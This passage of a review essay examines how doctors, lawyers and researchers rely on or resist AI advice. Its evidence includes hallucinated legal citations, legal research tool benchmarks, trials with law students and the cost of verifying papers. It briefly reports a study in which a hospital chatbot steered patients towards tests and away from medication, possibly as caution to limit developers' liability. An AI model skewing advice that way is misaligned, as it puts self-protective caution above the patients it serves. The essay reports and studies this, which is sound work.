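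The scoring exaggerates this reluctance somewhat. Ratings near the middle of the slider counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion was still scored as wrong. Participants also had no payment or patient at stake. Still, an average shift of a tenth is very little for advice from a source they knew to be 80% accurate.

Past disappointment may explain some of the resistance. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports a senior radiologist's remark that many colleagues had bad experiences with earlier detection software. Such distrust can be harmful. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors rejected most correct diagnoses when their trust was low. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors examining the gullet for early cancer, and in 16% of cases they disregarded a correct AI suggestion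 and got the diagnosis wrong.

These findings do not show that clinics should let the AI decide alone. A written case contains the facts its author thought relevant, whereas a doctor has to find them by asking questions and examining the patient. An AI's lead on written cases may shrink or disappear when nobody has gathered the relevant facts for it.

### In routine care

Studies in working hospitals are scarcer and measure different things. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which researchers tested whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A program could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't. The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct adoption. It is evidence against wholesale copying, but the test would not detect a doctor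 who accepted an occasional wrong statement.

AI advice can also reach doctors through their patients. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese public hospital, in which researchers gave the patients of some doctors access to a chatbot before the appointment. The chatbot tended to steer patients towards tests and away from medication, and the decisions reached in the consultations shifted the same way. The paper suggests that developers make chatbots cautious partly to limit their own legal exposure. The shift in decisions alone does not show whether the patients were better off.

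The doctor's liability may matter too, but none of these experiments varied it. A radiologist who overrules a written warning and clears a scan that later proves to show cancer is more likely to face a claim than one who calls back a healthy patient. This could make radiologists accept flags they doubt. None of the experiments tested time pressure either. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and a busy clinic would presumably leave less time for checking.

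Wrong advice misleads doctors as it does other users, whether it comes from a simulated product, an image model or a chatbot. Explanations also often fail to expose the errors. But doctors fit the pattern of deferring too readily less well, since experienced ones often rely on advice too little.

The size of these effects in practice is unknown. The AI was wrong in half of the cases in the trials with planted errors, and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. A good tool in a screening clinic might miss a cancer only once in many hundreds of scans. Such rare errors would mislead a radiologist less often, but each one would probably be harder to catch, as in the experiments on rare targets. No study described here followed doctors over the months in which they receive biopsy results for the patients they recalled but no feedback on the rest.

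## Lawyers and researchers working from documents

A lawyer who doubts an AI's account of a court decision can read the decision, and a researcher can read the papers an AI tool summarises. A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a scan can't look up whether the patient has cancer. Checking documents can still be hard, because they may run to hundreds of pages and understanding them takes training.

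### Four checks on one citation

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, quote an answer from Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, saying that police may make a limited search of a car without a warrant if the driver can't produce identification. The answer cited a real California decision, People v. Lopez. A lawyer who wanted to use this in court would have to answer four questions. The times below are illustrative.

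| Question | What the lawyer does | Time | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Looks up the citation in a database | 1 minute | Almost none |
| Does it support the claim? | Reads the decision | 30 minutes | Telling the court's ruling from the parties' arguments and from accounts of earlier cases |
| Is it still good law? | Finds and reads later decisions that overrule or limit it | 45 minutes | Which courts can overrule which |
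| Does it apply to the client? | Compares the facts, place, date and stage of proceedings | 2 hours or more | Experience in that area of law |

Lopez is a real case, but it does not support the claim. It overturned an earlier decision, Arturo D., that had allowed such searches. A lawyer who skims Lopez may stop reading at its account of the old rule.

Legal databases attach warnings to decisions that later courts have overruled, but a warning helps only a lawyer who looks up the overruled decision. In another example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI applied a standard for abortion laws that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a case that had only described the old standard, rather than the overruled decision, and the database marked that case with a positive symbol.

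Even a correct account of Lopez might not help a driver stopped in another state. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation makes a claim reliable only if the source has authority for the place, date, court and stage of the case in question.

At these rates, a lawyer can confirm in half an hour that all the cases in a brief with 30 citations exist. Reading them takes 15 hours, so it is tempting to stop after the first check.

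### Why nobody looked up the cases

In the best-known failure, Mata v. Avianca, the lawyers did not make even the one-minute check. Two lawyers bringing a personal injury claim against an airline filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Charlotin's database of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*, they said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

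The subscription made checking inconvenient, but the lawyers could have gone to a law library. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, ten minutes spent looking for a case costs $50. That is worth paying to avoid a $5,000 fine if the chance that the case is invented exceeds 1%. The lawyers evidently thought the chance was lower or never considered it. Their copies of the opinions could not confirm that the cases were real, because the copies came from the tool whose answers were in doubt. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith once the questions arose, so by then they may not have wanted to know whether the cases existed.

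Other lawyers correct the errors that are easy to fix but don't read the cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left in inaccurate descriptions of real cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

Charlotin's database held 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that by October 19 it held 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

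The database covers people who represent themselves as well as lawyers. With a few exceptions, it includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore misses errors that nobody noticed, and some of its growth may come from judges checking more carefully. It also can't show how common the problem is. When the database listed 719 cases, Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) pointed out that this was a tiny fraction of US litigation.

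In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 cases from the database and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. These lawyers may have poorer access to databases and fewer colleagues to check their work, but large firms may also be better at catching errors before anyone outside sees them.

### Tests of legal research tools

Legal research tools are supposed to prevent such errors by searching a database of real law and giving the results to a language model, which writes the answer. LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools between March and May 2024 with 202 questions, which they had registered in advance, and graded the answers by hand.

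They count an answer as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support its claims. An accurate answer is correct and has valid sources. An incomplete answer is either a refusal or a correct answer without sources.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
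| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Error rates in everyday use may have been lower. About a third of the questions concerned points on which courts disagreed or the law had changed, and another tenth contained a false assumption. An answer also counted as a hallucination if it contained a single false statement, which put Westlaw at a disadvantage because its answers were longer (350 words on average, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI). But hallucinations were common on general research questions too.

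Westlaw sometimes gave a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, perhaps because the software suppressed citations that carried a warning. This made checking harder, because lawyers had no case to look up for the claims most likely to be false.

These figures describe products from 2024, which the companies have since changed. Newer versions still make mistakes. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, which the lawyer had apparently used after August 2025. This single case doesn't show how often such errors occur.

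*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) later tested AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states, such as whether a state lets people collect benefits while they start a business. Lexis+ AI was right 64% of the time and Westlaw AI 58%. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so for that tool the researchers had to cut the background information they gave the others. The task also differed from the earlier one, so the results can't show whether the tools have improved.

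### A second opinion from another model

Software can also help with the second check, whether a case supports a claim. Demir gave AI models 5,314 passages from court opinions, each citing a case, and asked them to pick the ruling the case was cited for. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir had replaced the right option with a similar ruling from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six language models still picked a ruling in 38 to 86% of these passages.

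Demir then accepted an answer from the best of the six, Gemini 3.8 Flash, only if a much cheaper model agreed with it. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all passages, but the share that a person would have to review even though the right option was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. On these figures, requiring agreement is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, and in a court filing it surely is.

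All six models were cheaper ones run on low reasoning settings, so stronger models may do better. The method also leaves half of the wrong citations in place, and it does not test whether a case is still good law or applies to the client.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

A quoted passage doesn't show whether another part of the document changes the answer. Suppose clause 9 of a lease requires 60 days' notice, but clause 22 shortens this to 30 days for tenants who lose their job. If an assistant quotes only clause 9 to a tenant who has lost their job, the quotation is accurate but the answer is wrong. The tenant can confirm the quotation in seconds, but has to read the whole lease to find out whether it contains an exception.

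The same difference appears in the test by Afane and colleagues. When a tool reports that a state has a certain provision, it can cite the section for a lawyer to read, but checking a report that the state has no such provision requires reading the state's entire code. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions on the official list. Westlaw AI missed 9%, but half of the provisions it reported were not on the list.

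Lawyers for the US Department of Labor compiled the official list over more than six months, but they missed provisions too. Afane and colleagues ran a research tool called STARA on the same questions and checked every provision it reported that was not on the list. Of these 181 provisions, 135 were real and belonged on the list. Counting them as correct raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, although a sample of Westlaw's extra findings suggested that few were valid. Some of the researchers had also helped to develop STARA.

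Comparing two searches gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. The government listed ten states that support unemployed people who start businesses, and STARA found 14, including nine of the government's ten. If STARA finds 90% of such states in general, there should be about 15.6 of them (14 ÷ 0.9). The two searches together found 15, which suggests that at most one or two are missing. But this assumes that a law missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other, and both might miss a law that is oddly worded.

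Asking the same tool twice is a weaker test. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all 50, it changed 12 of 24 answers, which would give a user reason not to trust it. Westlaw AI repeated all 24 of its answers, but seven of them were wrong.

Designers can help by building tools that check for omissions. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes showing readers of sworn testimony summaries both the unsupported claims and the facts left out. A reader who sees that a summary omits the witness's change of story can look it up in the transcript. But if an AI also compiles the list of facts used to check the summary, that list may be incomplete.

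### Trials with law students

Experiments on AI in legal work have measured speed, quality and invented material, and the results differ. The first randomised trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, which searches legal sources. 127 students completed six legal tasks, some without AI and some with one of the tools. The figures for time and quality come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), which describes the working paper, and the hallucination counts come from vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), which quotes them from the paper.

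| | No AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, on five of the six tasks | – | 12–28% less | 14–37% less |
| Quality, on four of the six tasks | – | 10–28% higher | 8–15% higher |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 4 | 11 | 3 |

Both tools made the students' work clearer, better organised and more professional, and o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. Evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. A supervisor who judges a memo by its polish may therefore trust AI-assisted work too much.

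vLex, which makes Vincent AI, concludes that its tool hallucinates even less than human researchers, but a difference of three against four means nothing. If the students had been equally prone to errors with o1-preview and without AI, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would still occur about 12% of the time. The counts also cover only what remained in the finished work. They don't show how many errors the tools made or how many the students caught, so they can't give a rate of overreliance.

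A later trial tested whether relying on AI early in a project leaves people with a poorer grasp of the law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues gave some of about 100 law students AI for the first stage of a project and then took it away. The early use of AI did not reduce these students' later understanding of the legal principles, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. They also did better in the later work, according to an interview with Schwarcz, one of the researchers, in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* This is reassuring for someone who has to check an AI's next answer, but a single project can't show the effects of years of use.

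### The cost of verifying science

A review of scientific literature can contain false claims and omit relevant studies. A reader can check a quoted result against the original paper, but can't tell from the review alone whether its author overlooked a study that found the opposite.

Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that AI has made this checking more urgent without making it much easier. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept many unreliable papers from appearing. It takes much less of both with AI, but a reviewer still has to find the main claims and their evidence, work out the unstated assumptions, and decide whether the evidence supports the claims. Each reader who wants to verify the paper has to repeat much of this work.

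Scientists can keep up only as long as

number of papers × time to verify each one ≤ time available for verification

If reviewers have 10,000 hours and each paper takes five hours to verify, they can verify 2,000 papers. If AI doubles the number of papers to 4,000, they must halve the time they spend on each or leave half unchecked. Reviewers can use AI too, but Ma cites tests in which AI tools missed many significant errors in manuscripts. Ma also cites a *Nature* report that AI generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference.

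Ma gives two replies to the objection that better AI will write sounder papers and check them with less effort. The first is that careless or dishonest authors can keep using unreliable tools, which is convincing. The second is that anyone can produce many papers at once, while each still needs its own check. This reply is weaker because it depends on how much effort a check takes, and machine-checked proofs have already made one kind of verification in mathematics very easy. But a computer can't check in the same way whether a survey asked the right people.

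Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram linking every claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that readers do not have to reconstruct the argument from prose. This would make the paper's contents easier to check, but it would help less with omissions, because a study the author never found would also be missing from the diagram. An AI could also produce a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper.

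### From lay readers to practising experts

In experiments with the public, links made answers seem more credible even when the sources were bad, and many people never opened the links. Court records show that lawyers also submit citations they haven't read. The records don't show how often this happens, because courts record the failures they notice and not the briefs in which a lawyer opened every case and removed the errors.

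The trials with law students don't fill this gap, because they graded finished work rather than recording which sources each student opened. Students also don't risk losing a client or having an opponent find their mistakes. *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Scott, 2025) describes a test in which practising lawyers and four AI products answered the same 200 research questions. Alexi, which makes one of the products, reports that its product was 80% accurate and the lawyers 71%. But the lawyers worked without AI, so the test can't show whether they would have caught its mistakes. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (Artificial Lawyer, 2025).
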